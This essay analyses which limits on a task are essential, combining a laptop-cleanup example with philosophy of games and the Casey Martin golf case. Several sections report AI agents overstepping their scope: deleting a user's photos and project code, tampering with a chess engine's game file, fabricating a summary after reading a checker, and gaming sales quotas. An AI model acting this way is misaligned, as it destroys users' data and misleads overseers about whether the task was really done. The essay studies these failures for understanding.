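# Which constraints on a task are essential: constitutive features, side constraints and side effects in AI objectives

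## The features of a task and why they must be sorted

People who give a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system name a goal but say little about the limits on reaching it. Human workers fill in such limits from common knowledge. Designers of AI systems have to build them in by writing them down, training the system, or restricting what it can do, and the right method depends on the kind of limit. Some limits are part of the task itself, so an agent that ignores them has not done the task. Others apply to the agent while it works, whatever the task. Much of how people usually do a job is not required at all. Here, the agent is the system or person that carries out the task, and the principal is the person or body for whom the agent does it and who sets its terms.

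In the laptop task, an invented example, a user tells an agent to "free 20 GB on this laptop before my flight". The agent can run commands, delete and move files, and use a browser in which the user has saved a payment card. The disk holds a 60 GB photo library, a downloads folder, some old installers and many caches, which are temporary copies that programs keep to save time.

The freed space has to be usable. If the agent clears a cache that the system refills within the hour, the storage display improves for a while, but the user still boards with a full disk. Usability is therefore a constitutive feature, meaning that the agent has not properly done the task without it. The amount of space, the machine and the deadline are also constitutive features.

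The agent must not delete the user's photos, even though the request does not mention them. Deleting the whole library would take one command and free three times the space the user wanted. The user would have the 20 usable gigabytes they asked for before the flight, but they would have reason to complain about losing the photos. This kind of limit is a side constraint, which restricts how the agent pursues the goal without being part of the goal.

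Suppose instead that the agent buys a cloud storage plan on the saved card, uploads the photos and removes the local copies. This frees the space and keeps every photo, but the user can still object because nobody authorised the purchase. A saved card expands what the agent can do but not its authorisation scope, the set of actions that the principal has permitted.

Most people who run short of disk space empty the downloads folder first, but a user has no reason to complain if an agent starts with the old installers instead. The order is an incidental feature of the task, a habit the agent is free to change.

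### Part of the task, or merely binding

Whether a feature is part of the task and whether the agent must preserve it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In the laptop task, the pair of answers varies by feature.

| Feature | Part of the task? | Must the agent preserve it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB of usable space before the flight | Yes | Yes, unless the user changes the task | Constitutive feature |
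| The photos survive | No | Yes | Side constraint |
| No purchase on the user's card | No | Yes, unless the user agrees | Limit of permission |
| Downloads folder goes first | No | No | Incidental feature |

A missing permission works much like a side constraint that the user can easily lift. Both are binding but not constitutive. Philosophers draw a related distinction between constitutive rules, which create an activity, as the rules of chess do, and regulative rules, which govern conduct that would exist without them.

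Formal definitions of a task can blur the difference between constitutive features and side constraints. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) defines a problem by an initial state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. A task is a problem that someone has assigned to an agent, and a solution is a sequence of actions that reaches all of the goal states and none of the failure states. Deadlines fit this scheme well. In the paper's model of a simple driving task, the goal is to pass a certain position before time 5 with energy to spare. But if "photos gone" is a failure state, an agent that erases the library has failed at freeing disk space, which is an odd description of what went wrong. That may be good enough for scoring an agent, but it hides where the limit comes from. When the user next asks the agent to install a printer,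 the 20 GB target and the flight deadline no longer apply, but the photos need the same protection as before. The designer would have to repeat that failure state in every task the user assigns.

The difference between the two questions also matters when the user changes the instructions. If the user writes "12 GB will do", the agent may stop at 12. The figure of 20 was constitutive of the earlier task, so the user has replaced that task with a new one. The agent could not have done this by deciding for itself that 12 was close enough. If the user writes "the photos are backed up, delete them", the task stays the same, but there is one less limit on how the agent may carry it out. The user cannot lift every side constraint this way. If the photos belonged to someone else who shares the laptop, the user's permission might not be enough.

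### Two opposite errors

An agent that drops an essential constraint does damage, but so can an agent that gets a fact wrong. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reports a real case close to the invented one. The developer Nick Davidov said he had asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop, and that it deleted a folder holding 15 years of her photos. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, dates the event to 7 February 2026. Davidov recovered the files through an iCloud backup feature. According to the agent's message, its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. Nothing in this suggests that the agent ranked photos below tidiness. It was wrong about what the folder held, so a better grasp of which constraints were essential would not have prevented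 the deletion.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, from cases in which an agent deliberately works towards a harmful result because it has misread what the user wants. In the opening example, an agent has to set up a restricted account on a machine that accepts remote logins. It switches on password logins for the whole system because it mistakes the global change for a requirement of the task. The paper attributes such cases to the instruction, which is an imperfect statement of what the user intends because nobody can list every relevant rule and expectation.

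Agents seem to do more harm by misreading a task than by making slips in carrying it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 130 of them, the model took an action that did not match the user's intent. The paper attributes 76 of these to a wrong goal, 50 to a wrong scope and 27 to incorrect use of a tool, with some overlap. In one case of wrong scope, an agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code. Of the reports that show whether recovery was possible, 40% describe an irreversible total or partial loss. People seldom post about tasks that go well, so none of these figures is a failure rate. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, offers similar evidence. On its side-effect checks, GPT-5.5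 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, often did harm while making progress on the visible task.

The opposite error is to treat an incidental feature as fixed. An agent that insists on starting with the downloads folder, and asks about each file in it, may not finish before boarding begins. Graders of AI-written code have made the same error. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems in a software engineering benchmark that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject working solutions. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the auditors chose problems with many failures.

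In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both errors appear in the benchmark's graders. Some tests require implementation details that aren't in the prompt, and others check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. Programmers wrote the strict tests to check one particular change to the code, so the tests check how that change was made as well as what it was supposed to do.

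Constraints that are too strict can also lead to the damage they are meant to prevent. Zhong's team found 41 reports in which a sandbox, which limits the files a command can touch, was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and software builds. Users then get repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox, which pushes them to disable it. Zhong and colleagues describe the same pattern with approval prompts, where users who face too many either approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off.

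### Objective, reward and permission

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. In it, a state s describes the situation, here the contents of the disk and the minutes left. An action a is something the agent can do in that state, such as deleting a folder. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

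A policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward function scores states or actions, and training or planning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Designers can rarely score what they want directly, so they score a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as the free space shown on the storage display instead of the space the user can fill.

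Suppose a designer sets the discount factor γ to 0.99 and gives a single reward of 1 at the step where free disk space reaches 20 GB. Deleting the photo library takes one action and yields a return of 1. Clearing caches and installers takes, say, 40 actions and yields 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, so the best policy under this reward is to delete the photos. The usual advice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, is to reward what the agent should achieve and not how it does so. This rightly keeps habits involving the downloads folder out of the reward. But side constraints also concern how the agent acts, so a designer who follows the advice strictly leaves them out too.

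The designer can protect the photos in three places. One is the objective, which states in words or a formula what the agent should bring about. If the objective is "Free 20 GB and keep every photo", keeping the photos is a condition of success, and an agent that loses one has failed even if it frees the space.

Putting the same limit in the reward makes it a deduction that the agent weighs against the rest of the reward. A deduction of 0.2 for deleting the library leaves 0.8, which still beats the 0.68 for clearing the caches. The deduction has to exceed about 0.32 before clearing the caches wins, or about 0.98 if that job takes 400 actions. A very large deduction would make the agent clear the caches here, but if every deletion carries some small risk to the photos, it would also teach the agent to delete nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*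 (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar problem for impact penalties, which are deductions that grow with how much the agent changes its surroundings. Where small actions have large consequences, a light penalty allows side effects and anything heavier stops the agent from acting.

A permission changes which actions are open to the agent. If the operating system refuses every change to the photo folder, the agent cannot alter the photos even if doing so would help with its task. But permissions apply to particular tools and places, while the user cares about results. Zhong's team counted 77 reports involving a gap of this kind, in which a block on a built-in tool did not cover the command line, so an agent could, for example, still delete a file there. Permissions also cannot express a constitutive feature of the task. For example, allowing an agent to delete caches does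 not ensure that the freed space stays free.

### Side effects and the frame problem

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, took up unstated limits on a task under the heading of side effects. A side effect is a change that the agent causes but that the task was not meant to bring about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding harmful side effects as the first of five practical research problems. Its example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase because the quickest path runs through it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage walls, electrical sockets and many other things, and listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest,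 so the agent can cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. The paper suggests that the designer wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to hope for a general remedy, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture. Lindner and colleagues express the same idea by splitting the reward into a task part and an environment part. The environment part covers how the agent should behave whatever its task. This split is close to the distinction between constitutive features and side constraints, but side effects differ from breaches of a constraint. Nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, as Amodei and colleagues note, and the unauthorised cloud plan would breach a constraint without damaging anything.

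A footnote in the 2016 paper links side effects to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with the rules that painting an object gives it a new colour and moving it gives it a new position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved from the house to the garden, these rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules. An agent with 50 commands and 100,000 files would need about five million.

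Logicians wanted to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express this law, because the law has an open-ended set of exceptions and adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can make a conclusion no longer follow, and these have more or less solved the technical problem.

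That solution only partly helps with the laptop. The agent can use the law of inertia to predict what will stay the same, but it needs to know what should. If it treated the law as an instruction and changed nothing, it could not free any space. Its problem is closer to the wider frame problem, still disputed by philosophers, of how to identify what is relevant without examining everything. What is relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but that the shelf is empty if it is cleaning the cupboard.

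Even an instruction to "leave most things unchanged" depends on how one describes the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when Fodor's fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off counts as changing every particle in the universe. Amodei's team described the same problem with a spinning fan, which counts as constant or constantly changing depending on how the designer represents the state.

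## Constitutive and regulative rules

Whether a limit belongs to a task depends on what the task is, and people seldom state this explicitly. Games are an exception, because their rules state which ways of reaching the goal a player may use. Philosophers have therefore used games since the 1950s to explain how a limit on means can be part of an activity.

### Rules that come before the moves

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) addressed a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. The custom of promising seems worth having because of the good it does, yet someone who has made a promise may not break it just because breaking it would do a little more good. Rawls answered that people can justify a practice by its results without letting participants judge each act by its results. He used "practice" to mean an activity, such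 as a game, a trial or a parliament, whose rules set out its roles, moves, penalties and defences.

Rawls thought that philosophers missed this because they held a "summary" view of rules, on which a rule records past decisions. Someone who has several times decided not to tell dying people what their illness is may turn those decisions into a rule. The situations existed before the rule did, and anyone may set the rule aside when it gives the wrong answer. On the "practice" view, the rules come first. Anyone can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood, but stealing a base or striking out is possible only if the game of baseball exists.

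A batter who asks for four strikes because four would be best on this occasion is either joking or does not understand the game. The batter may argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but that is an argument for changing the rules, and it does not entitle a player to stay at the plate under the current ones. Rawls did not conclude that people must follow a practice whatever happens. Promising has its own accepted excuses, and one of them may be that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. But the practice does not give people a general licence to weigh each case afresh.

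Both kinds of rule appear in the laptop task. "Empty the downloads folder first" is a summary of what usually works, while the 20 GB target is more like the three-strikes rule in baseball.

John Searle turned Rawls's contrast between two ways of thinking about rules into a contrast between two kinds of rule. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he gave etiquette as an example of regulative rules and said that constitutive rules "create or define new forms of behavior". He thought constitutive rules often take the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, attacking the king so that no legal move can save it (X) counts as checkmate (Y) in chess (C).

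That form is a poor test of which rules are constitutive. García-Carpintero points out in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds* that a constitutive rule can be a plain command, such as "Castle only if the castling king is not in check" (castling moves the king and a rook together). It is also easy to rewrite any command as a statement about what counts as what. Searle's other test was whether a rule makes new descriptions of behaviour possible. But Reiland objects in *Constitutive Rules* that traffic rules do this too, since nobody could make a "legal right turn" without them.

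The distinction works better when applied to a particular activity. In García-Carpintero's example, the castling rule helps make chess the game it is, whereas the rule that players must press the clock with the hand that moved the piece only regulates how they play it. Similarly, a ban on web access may be only a security measure in a programming job, but in a closed-book test it is part of the task.

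### When the slow way is the goal

Bernard Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, described work as "technical activity", in which a person looks for the most efficient available means to an end. By that standard golf seems absurd. Someone who wants a small ball in a hole could put it there by hand, and would hardly walk several hundred yards away and hit it with a stick. But a golfer's end is to get the ball into the holes in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is a swing with a golf club. Carrying the ball is not a faster way to reach that end, because it does not reach it at all. (Whether walking between strokes is also part of golf is a harder question, which reached the US Supreme Court in a dispute over a golf cart.)

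*The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) divides game-playing into four elements, three of which take their names from the Latin *ludus*, meaning game. The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as the ball being in the hole or the jumper being on the far side of the bar. The lusory means are the permitted ways of reaching that goal. Constitutive rules forbid more efficient ways, such as carrying the ball or climbing over the bar on a ladder. The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of these rules just so that the activity can take place. Winning is a separate, lusory goal, which a player can reach only by the permitted means. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

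A dialogue in the 1973 paper shows how the same ban can have a different status for two people. Smith wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert, and the fastest route runs through B, but officials forbid going that way. Smith asks whether there are dragons at B, learns that there is simply a rule, and starts a petition to revoke it. Jones refuses to sign. Jones has no particular interest in being at C, but is racing a rival from A to C without going through B. The ban is part of what Jones is trying to do and a pointless obstacle for Smith, but an observer who saw only the rule and the route could not tell the two travellers apart.

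A limit on means can also be part of a goal outside games. Suits imagined a Professor Snooze asleep beneath a man-eating plant, near a "Keep off the grass" sign. A rescuer who runs across the lawn breaks the rule but still saves Snooze. In another version, a murderer is approaching, and the rescuer could shoot him but has a deep commitment never to kill. The rescuer tries to seize the weapon instead and arrives too late. Suits took the goal here to be saving Snooze without killing anyone, so the limit is part of the end, as it is in golf.

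The murderer case makes constitutive features and side constraints hard to tell apart, because any scrupulous person could be described as pursuing "the goal, but morally". That description fits how the rescuer sees the matter, but the principal sets the terms of the task. If a bystander shouts "Save him!" and the rescuer does so by shooting the murderer, the rescuer has done what the bystander asked, even if the rescuer believes the killing was terribly wrong. The rule against killing is a side constraint that the rescuer would bring to every other task as well.

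In the opposite case, Suits's racing driver keeps every constitutive rule of racing but breaks a side constraint that matters far more than the race. A child crawls onto the track, and the driver can avoid the child only by leaving the track, which means disqualification. The driver stays on and runs the child over. Suits insisted that the driver is still playing the game, and more wholeheartedly than most.

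### Can a cheat win?

Suits drew a strong conclusion from the way that rules and ends fit together in games. Someone who lies about a golf score may receive the trophy but has not won. The argument has three premises:

1. A person can win a game only by playing it.
2. A person is playing a game only if they obey its constitutive rules.
3. A cheat breaks a constitutive rule.

It follows that a cheat is not playing and so cannot win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), philosophers of sport call this conclusion the logical incompatibility thesis. It is associated with strict formalism, the view that a game consists only of its written rules. The reasoning is valid, so critics have to reject a premise, and most reject the second.

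The baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry is a well-known counterexample. He is in the sport's Hall of Fame, although people generally accept that he threw spitballs throughout his career. A spitball is an illegal pitch with a foreign substance put on the ball to make its flight unpredictable. If the second premise were true, Perry would not have pitched in the games where he threw spitballs, and García-Carpintero adds that Perry's teammates would not have played in them either.

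The official rules of chess allow a game to survive illegal moves, even though chess looks like a better fit for Suits, since an illegal move seems to be no move at all. Under the international rules that García-Carpintero cites, a player loses after three violations, which presupposes that there was a game to lose. The US rules go further, because if the players discover an illegal move only after each side has made ten more moves, the move stands and the game goes on.

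Reiland holds that players cannot break some rules of chess, such as the rule on how pawns move, while continuing to play. The US rule counts against this view, at least for illegal moves that both players overlook. Reiland also discusses a game from the 2017 World Blitz Championship in which Magnus Carlsen gave check and his opponent, Ernesto Inarkiev, replied with an illegal move that gave check in return. Carlsen moved his king, and Inarkiev called the arbiter. In their final ruling, the officials cancelled the illegal move but not the game, which was to resume from the last legal position.

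Suits's partial answer was to treat rules with fixed penalties as extensions of the constitutive rules, so that a player who breaks one is still playing the game. A hockey player, for example, may break such a rule on purpose because the advantage is worth the penalty. This accounts for the deliberate foul, but not for the case of Perry, who was trying to avoid any penalty. Reiland also doubts that rules with penalties are less central. Standing behind the line and hitting the ball with the racket are both part of what a tennis serve is, but a player who serves with a foot over the line commits a fault and plays on, while one who throws the ball over the net has stopped playing tennis.

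Fred D'Agostino also criticized formalism, arguing that it leaves out a game's "ethos", the unofficial, implicit conventions that determine how the rules apply in concrete circumstances. Amateur footballers often ignore the offside rule, which is crucial in a World Cup final, and basketball players apply the rules on contact and travelling differently in different settings. Football also has conventions that are not in its rules, such as kicking the ball out of play when someone needs medical attention.

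The ethos explains why a newcomer who has memorised the rulebook can still misjudge what players will accept. But it describes what a community tolerates, which may be bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics object that, on this view, a convention of spitting at opponents would bind players as much as any other. An agent that learned a task only by watching people do it would have the same problem, because shortcuts that everyone takes would seem permitted.

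Some philosophers therefore appeal to the purpose of the game. In an 1887 baseball game, a Louisville player who had just scored held back the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade interference only by base runners, and the player was no longer one. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. John Russell argues that reading the rules literally would have turned baseball into a wrestling match. The rule-makers later changed the text to match the umpire's ruling.

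### Not done, or done wrongly

García-Carpintero thinks that the critics are right about cheats but wrong to give up on constitutive rules. He blames the way Suits and others understood such rules, which he calls descriptive formalism. On this view, a constitutive rule states a condition that an act must meet to be an act of that kind. A chess player who moves king and rook while in check has not castled, just as a liquid with the wrong chemical composition is not water. García-Carpintero calls this a misfire, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an attempt that fails to perform the act at all.

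García-Carpintero defends normative formalism, on which the prohibition is part of the definition. Castling is partly defined as a move that a player may not make while in check, so someone who makes it in check has still castled, but illegally. Austin calls this an abuse, an act that takes place but in a way that it should not. Timothy Williamson had already argued for such a view of assertion, on which people should assert only what they know. People who assert things they don't know have still asserted them, and the rule would be pointless if that were impossible.

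The repair keeps the idea that rules make a game what it is, while still allowing us to say that Perry pitched. Without the second premise, the rules about results determine whether an improper win stands, so officials can void a cheat's win while accepting that the game was played.

Some people who break a game's rules have stopped playing it. Suits described one, a spoilsport who, when checkmated, replies that the king is not immobile and waves it about in the air. Ishani Maitra imagined another, a batter called Derek who has had three strikes and refuses to leave because a fourth would be more fun for the crowd. García-Carpintero argues that players must be committed to answering to the rules, and that nobody could rationally have that commitment while behaving as a spoilsport does. A cheat can have it and still break the rules. Reiland similarly says that a player accepts the rules as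 being in force, which is different from obeying them, and Derek publicly refuses to accept the three-strikes rule.

An agent whose work lacks a constitutive feature of a task may likewise have failed to do the task at all, or may have done it badly. But an agent that breaches a side constraint can still have done the task itself without fault, as the racing driver did.

Classing an attempt as "not done" rather than "done wrongly" changes what we can learn from a score. For example, two hypothetical agents might each attempt a task 100 times.

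| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Done properly | 60 | 60 |
| Done, but by breaking a rule of the task | 25 | 5 |
| Not done | 15 | 35 |

A grader who looks only at the end result gives A 85% and B 65%. A grader who treats every breach as a misfire gives both 60%. Neither score shows that B breaks the rules a fifth as often as A, or that most of B's failures happen without a breach. A principal who has to clean up after breaches would want to know both facts.

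In training, the difference between scoring a cheat as "not done" and as "done wrongly" affects what the agent learns. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a recorded win and 0 otherwise, against an opponent it can never beat fairly. If the grader catches nine cheats in ten and scores them as "not done", they earn 0, the same as an honest loss. The tenth earns 1, so the expected reward is 0.1 for cheating and 0 for honest play. With this scoring, any chance of escaping detection makes cheating the better policy. If the grader instead scores detected cheats as "done wrongly" and deducts d, the expected reward for cheating is 0.1 − 0.9d, which is negative once d exceeds about 0.11. A grader could also deduct points for misfires, but only if it recorded why each attempt failed.

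The opposite mistake is to treat a misfire as a flawed success. An agent that invents the contents of a missing report has failed to write a summary at all, because it had nothing to summarise. Giving it partial credit for an inaccurate summary would reward it for producing text in the right format.

### Tasks that are not games

Unlike golf, fetching coffee is defined by its result, a cup of coffee on the principal's desk, and it does not matter whether the agent takes the stairs or the lift. An agent that steals the coffee has still fetched it. The ban on theft, like the sign on the lawn, has its own purpose and exists independently of the errand, though it is far more serious. If the principal instead says "buy me a coffee", paying becomes part of the task, because handing over money counts as buying only under the rules of a practice. An agent that steals the coffee has then also failed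 to do what the principal asked.

An exam is much closer to a game. The prelusory goal is a paper full of correct answers, and copying them from a hidden phone would be efficient. The rules forbid this because the examiners want to know what the candidate can do unaided, so working unaided is part of the task. It is part of the task even though candidates lack Suits's lusory attitude, since they accept the rules to get a qualification that employers rely on, not just to experience sitting an exam. Both kinds of failure also occur in exams. A candidate who copies one answer has still sat the exam, though dishonestly, but one who sends a friend in their place has not sat it.

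With translation, the answer depends on which means one has in mind. The translator may use a dictionary, a computer or neither, and may start with the last chapter. But a text is a translation only if it relates to the original in the right way. Handing over a fluent passage made up without regard to the original is a misfire, whereas a version with several mistranslated sentences is still a translation, though a faulty one. If an agent finds an existing translation and delivers that, a principal who only wanted to read the book may be satisfied, but a publisher who commissioned a new version has not received one. The finished page could be the same in both cases, which differ, as with Smith and Jones, in what the person wanted.

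Descriptive formalism handles theorem proving better than its rival does. A proof has to get from accepted assumptions to the stated conclusion by valid steps. If a step fails and nobody can repair it, the theorem remains unproved, and it would be odd to call it improperly proved. Validity is therefore constitutive of the task. How the proof was found doesn't matter, so a lucky guess or an exhaustive computer search is as good as an insight if the proof is valid. The principal can also add limits, such as asking for a proof that avoids a particular axiom. A valid proof that uses the axiom would then establish the theorem without completing the assignment.

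García-Carpintero's argument for the normative version concerns games and speech acts, and it should not be extended to every task. For each constitutive feature, a designer has to ask whether an attempt that lacks it is a defective example of the task or not an example at all. In the laptop task, an agent that frees no lasting space has not done the job. An agent that frees 20 GB an hour after take-off has done it too late to be of use, though whether to call the job late or undone depends on what the user needed the space for.

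### A chess engine and a file to edit

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

Suits would say that those models did not win. García-Carpintero's account leads to that verdict less directly, because on his account a cheat can still be playing. But Perry's spitball was a pitch, and an illegal chess move is at least an attempt at a move. An agent that rewrites the file storing the position, so that its opponent is suddenly lost, has not made a move of any kind, legal or illegal. The edit resembles the spoilsport's waving king more than a spitball. If "beat" meant "win at chess", the agent has not done the task, whatever result the software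 records. If the principal had wanted to find out whether the software was secure, the same edit might have been what they asked for. As with the trip from A to C, the ban on tampering comes from the activity the principal had in mind, and the word "beat" only points to that activity.

One chess set-up cannot show how common such behaviour is. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess set-up a toy setting and test models in eight other settings, five of which involve no coding. They define specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend but that still scores highly. Every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have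 since replaced all three.

The researchers also compared four openly available models with versions that developers had trained further in reasoning through reinforcement learning. The further-trained model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to game them.

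Their definition covers both misfires and abuses. In the data-entry setting, one of the files that should describe the task is empty, and the prompt includes a warning that a program will check only loosely for an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen, which is a misfire. In the customer-service setting, the model is instructed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. A model games this by leaving out the link more often when the customer is hostile. This is an abuse because the customer has still received help.

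The sales setting has both kinds of rule. A model that is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter can reach it by logging a colleague's sale as its own, even though it made no sale. It can also log a sale at a larger discount than the company allows, which is a real sale on forbidden terms. The published measure counts either one as gaming if the model reaches its quota. That is reasonable for measuring how often models pursue a score, but a manager would have to correct the two entries differently.

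Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried giving models a way to "bail out" of a task they could not complete, and telling them not to exploit particular features of the setting. Both changes reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it. The bail-out option gives a model a way to report "not done", which is missing from a bare instruction to win or to meet a quota. Telling models what not to exploit puts the ban in the instruction, but only for shortcuts the designer has already thought of.

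## How to test whether a feature is essential

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their rules for disabled people, unless a change would "fundamentally alter the nature" of what the business offers. To apply the Act to a rule that golfers must walk between strokes, judges had to decide what is essential to tournament golf and what only usually goes with it. An agent has the same problem when it works out which features of a task it may change.

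### Does a golfer have to walk?

The U.S. Supreme Court case *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001) concerned a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that had wasted his right leg. Walking a course caused Martin pain and put him at risk of blood clots, haemorrhage and a broken shin. The PGA Tour, which runs professional tournaments in the United States, let players ride in carts during the first two stages of its qualifying competition but not in the third. Martin got through two stages and asked to ride in the third. The Tour refused to waive the rule or to look at his medical records, and he sued.

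The Tour conceded that a cart was a reasonable change and that Martin could not compete without one. It argued that the Act did not protect competitors, but the Court rejected this. The Tour also argued that a cart would fundamentally alter the tournament. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, described two ways a change could do that. It might alter an aspect of golf so essential that it would be unacceptable even if it affected every player equally, such as widening the hole from three inches to six. Or it might be a peripheral change that gave the disabled player an advantage over the others as well as access to the competition.

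Stevens held that using a cart did not alter an essential aspect of golf. He considered the essence of the game to be shot-making, using clubs to get a ball from the tee to the hole in as few strokes as possible. The Rules of Golf, which apply to both amateurs and professionals, do not forbid carts, and the Tour had taken its walking rule from a list of optional conditions in an appendix. The Tour allowed carts on its senior tour, in open qualifying rounds and sometimes where walking from one green to a distant next tee would slow play. Stevens took these exceptions as evidence that walking was not indispensable even to tournaments.

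The Tour said that the walking rule was meant to add fatigue to the skill of shot-making, so whether a cart would give Martin an advantage depended on how much fatigue walking caused. Arnold Palmer and Jack Nicklaus testified that fatigue matters, and Palmer added that he had lost national championships by a single stroke, but neither gave an opinion on whether a cart would put Martin ahead. A physiologist calculated that walking the five miles of a course uses about 500 calories, spread over five hours with many chances to rest. The trial judge found that the fatigue from walking the course was not significant under normal circumstances. The judge also found that even with a cart, Martin had to walk about a mile and a quarter between cart and ball, and became more tired than able-bodied players who walked the whole way.

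These two findings support different conclusions. If walking tires hardly anyone, the rule does little for its stated purpose and the Tour has little reason to keep it. If Martin is more tired than his rivals even with a cart, the rule may be sound and only he needs an exception. The Court ruled seven to two that Martin could ride. The majority relied on both findings but said the one about Martin was enough. Tour commissioner Tim Finchem still expected to keep the walking requirement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Lets Disabled Golfer Martin Use Cart*.

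Judges can disagree about a rule's purpose. One day after a federal appeals court ruled for Martin, another ruled against Ford Olinger, a disabled golfer who had sued the US Golf Association (USGA) over its walking rule. That court accepted that the US Open was meant to test stamina, so players who rode in carts would be in a different kind of competition.

### The rule-maker's view

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued in dissent that the majority's question had no answer. "Essential" normally means necessary for achieving some object. In his view, a game has no object except amusement, so none of its rules is essential. Eighteen holes and a ten-foot basketball hoop are arbitrary, supported only by tradition and the insistence of the sport's ruling body. The Tour also doesn't have to offer traditional golf. It may require everyone to walk, just as baseball's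 American League lets a designated hitter bat for the pitcher, and people who dislike that version can stop watching. On this view, the law gives Martin access only to the game that the Tour offers.

Scalia also attacked the evidence about fatigue. He argued that a competition uses uniform rules to measure unequal abilities, so judges who adjust the rules to a competitor's particular weakness even out the differences the contest is supposed to measure. He imagined parents asking a court to give a child with attention deficit disorder a fourth strike in baseball. The majority had noted that luck, such as a change in the wind, may affect scores more than walking does. Scalia answered that luck affects players at random, while a cart would help the same player every time. Small effects can matter at this level. Cromer (2003), in *Creating an Uncomfortable Fit in Applying the ADA to Professional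 Sports*, cites the Tour's figure that only 2.32 strokes per round separated the first and hundredth players in its 1997 scoring averages.

In his dissent, Scalia reasons that because no rule serves a purpose outside the game, no rule matters more than another. This inference is weak. Suits would agree that nobody needs to hit a ball with a stick, but once people have taken up golf, the rule that they must use a club contributes more to the game than the rule about how they travel between shots. Scalia accepted that if players had to dribble a large ball and put it through a hoop, nobody could reasonably call the game golf. But he said this could not be the majority's test, since the majority seemed to think that merely widening the hole might fundamentally alter golf.

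Scalia's argument is stronger on who should decide. He thought it was a close question whether the Tour ought to let Martin ride, but that the Tour should answer it. Cromer agrees that only a sport's governing body has the expertise to say what is essential to the sport. *The Dilemma of Ignorance*, a commentary on the case, similarly describes the judges as ruling on golf with little information and even less expertise, and treats this as a growing problem in appeals courts generally. Stevens replied that Congress had exempted private clubs and religious organisations from this part of the Act, but not sports, and that the word "fundamentally" in the Act would be largely superfluous if organisers could make any rule essential by declaring it so. That is a good answer about the statute, but it does not show that judges know more about golf than the Tour does.

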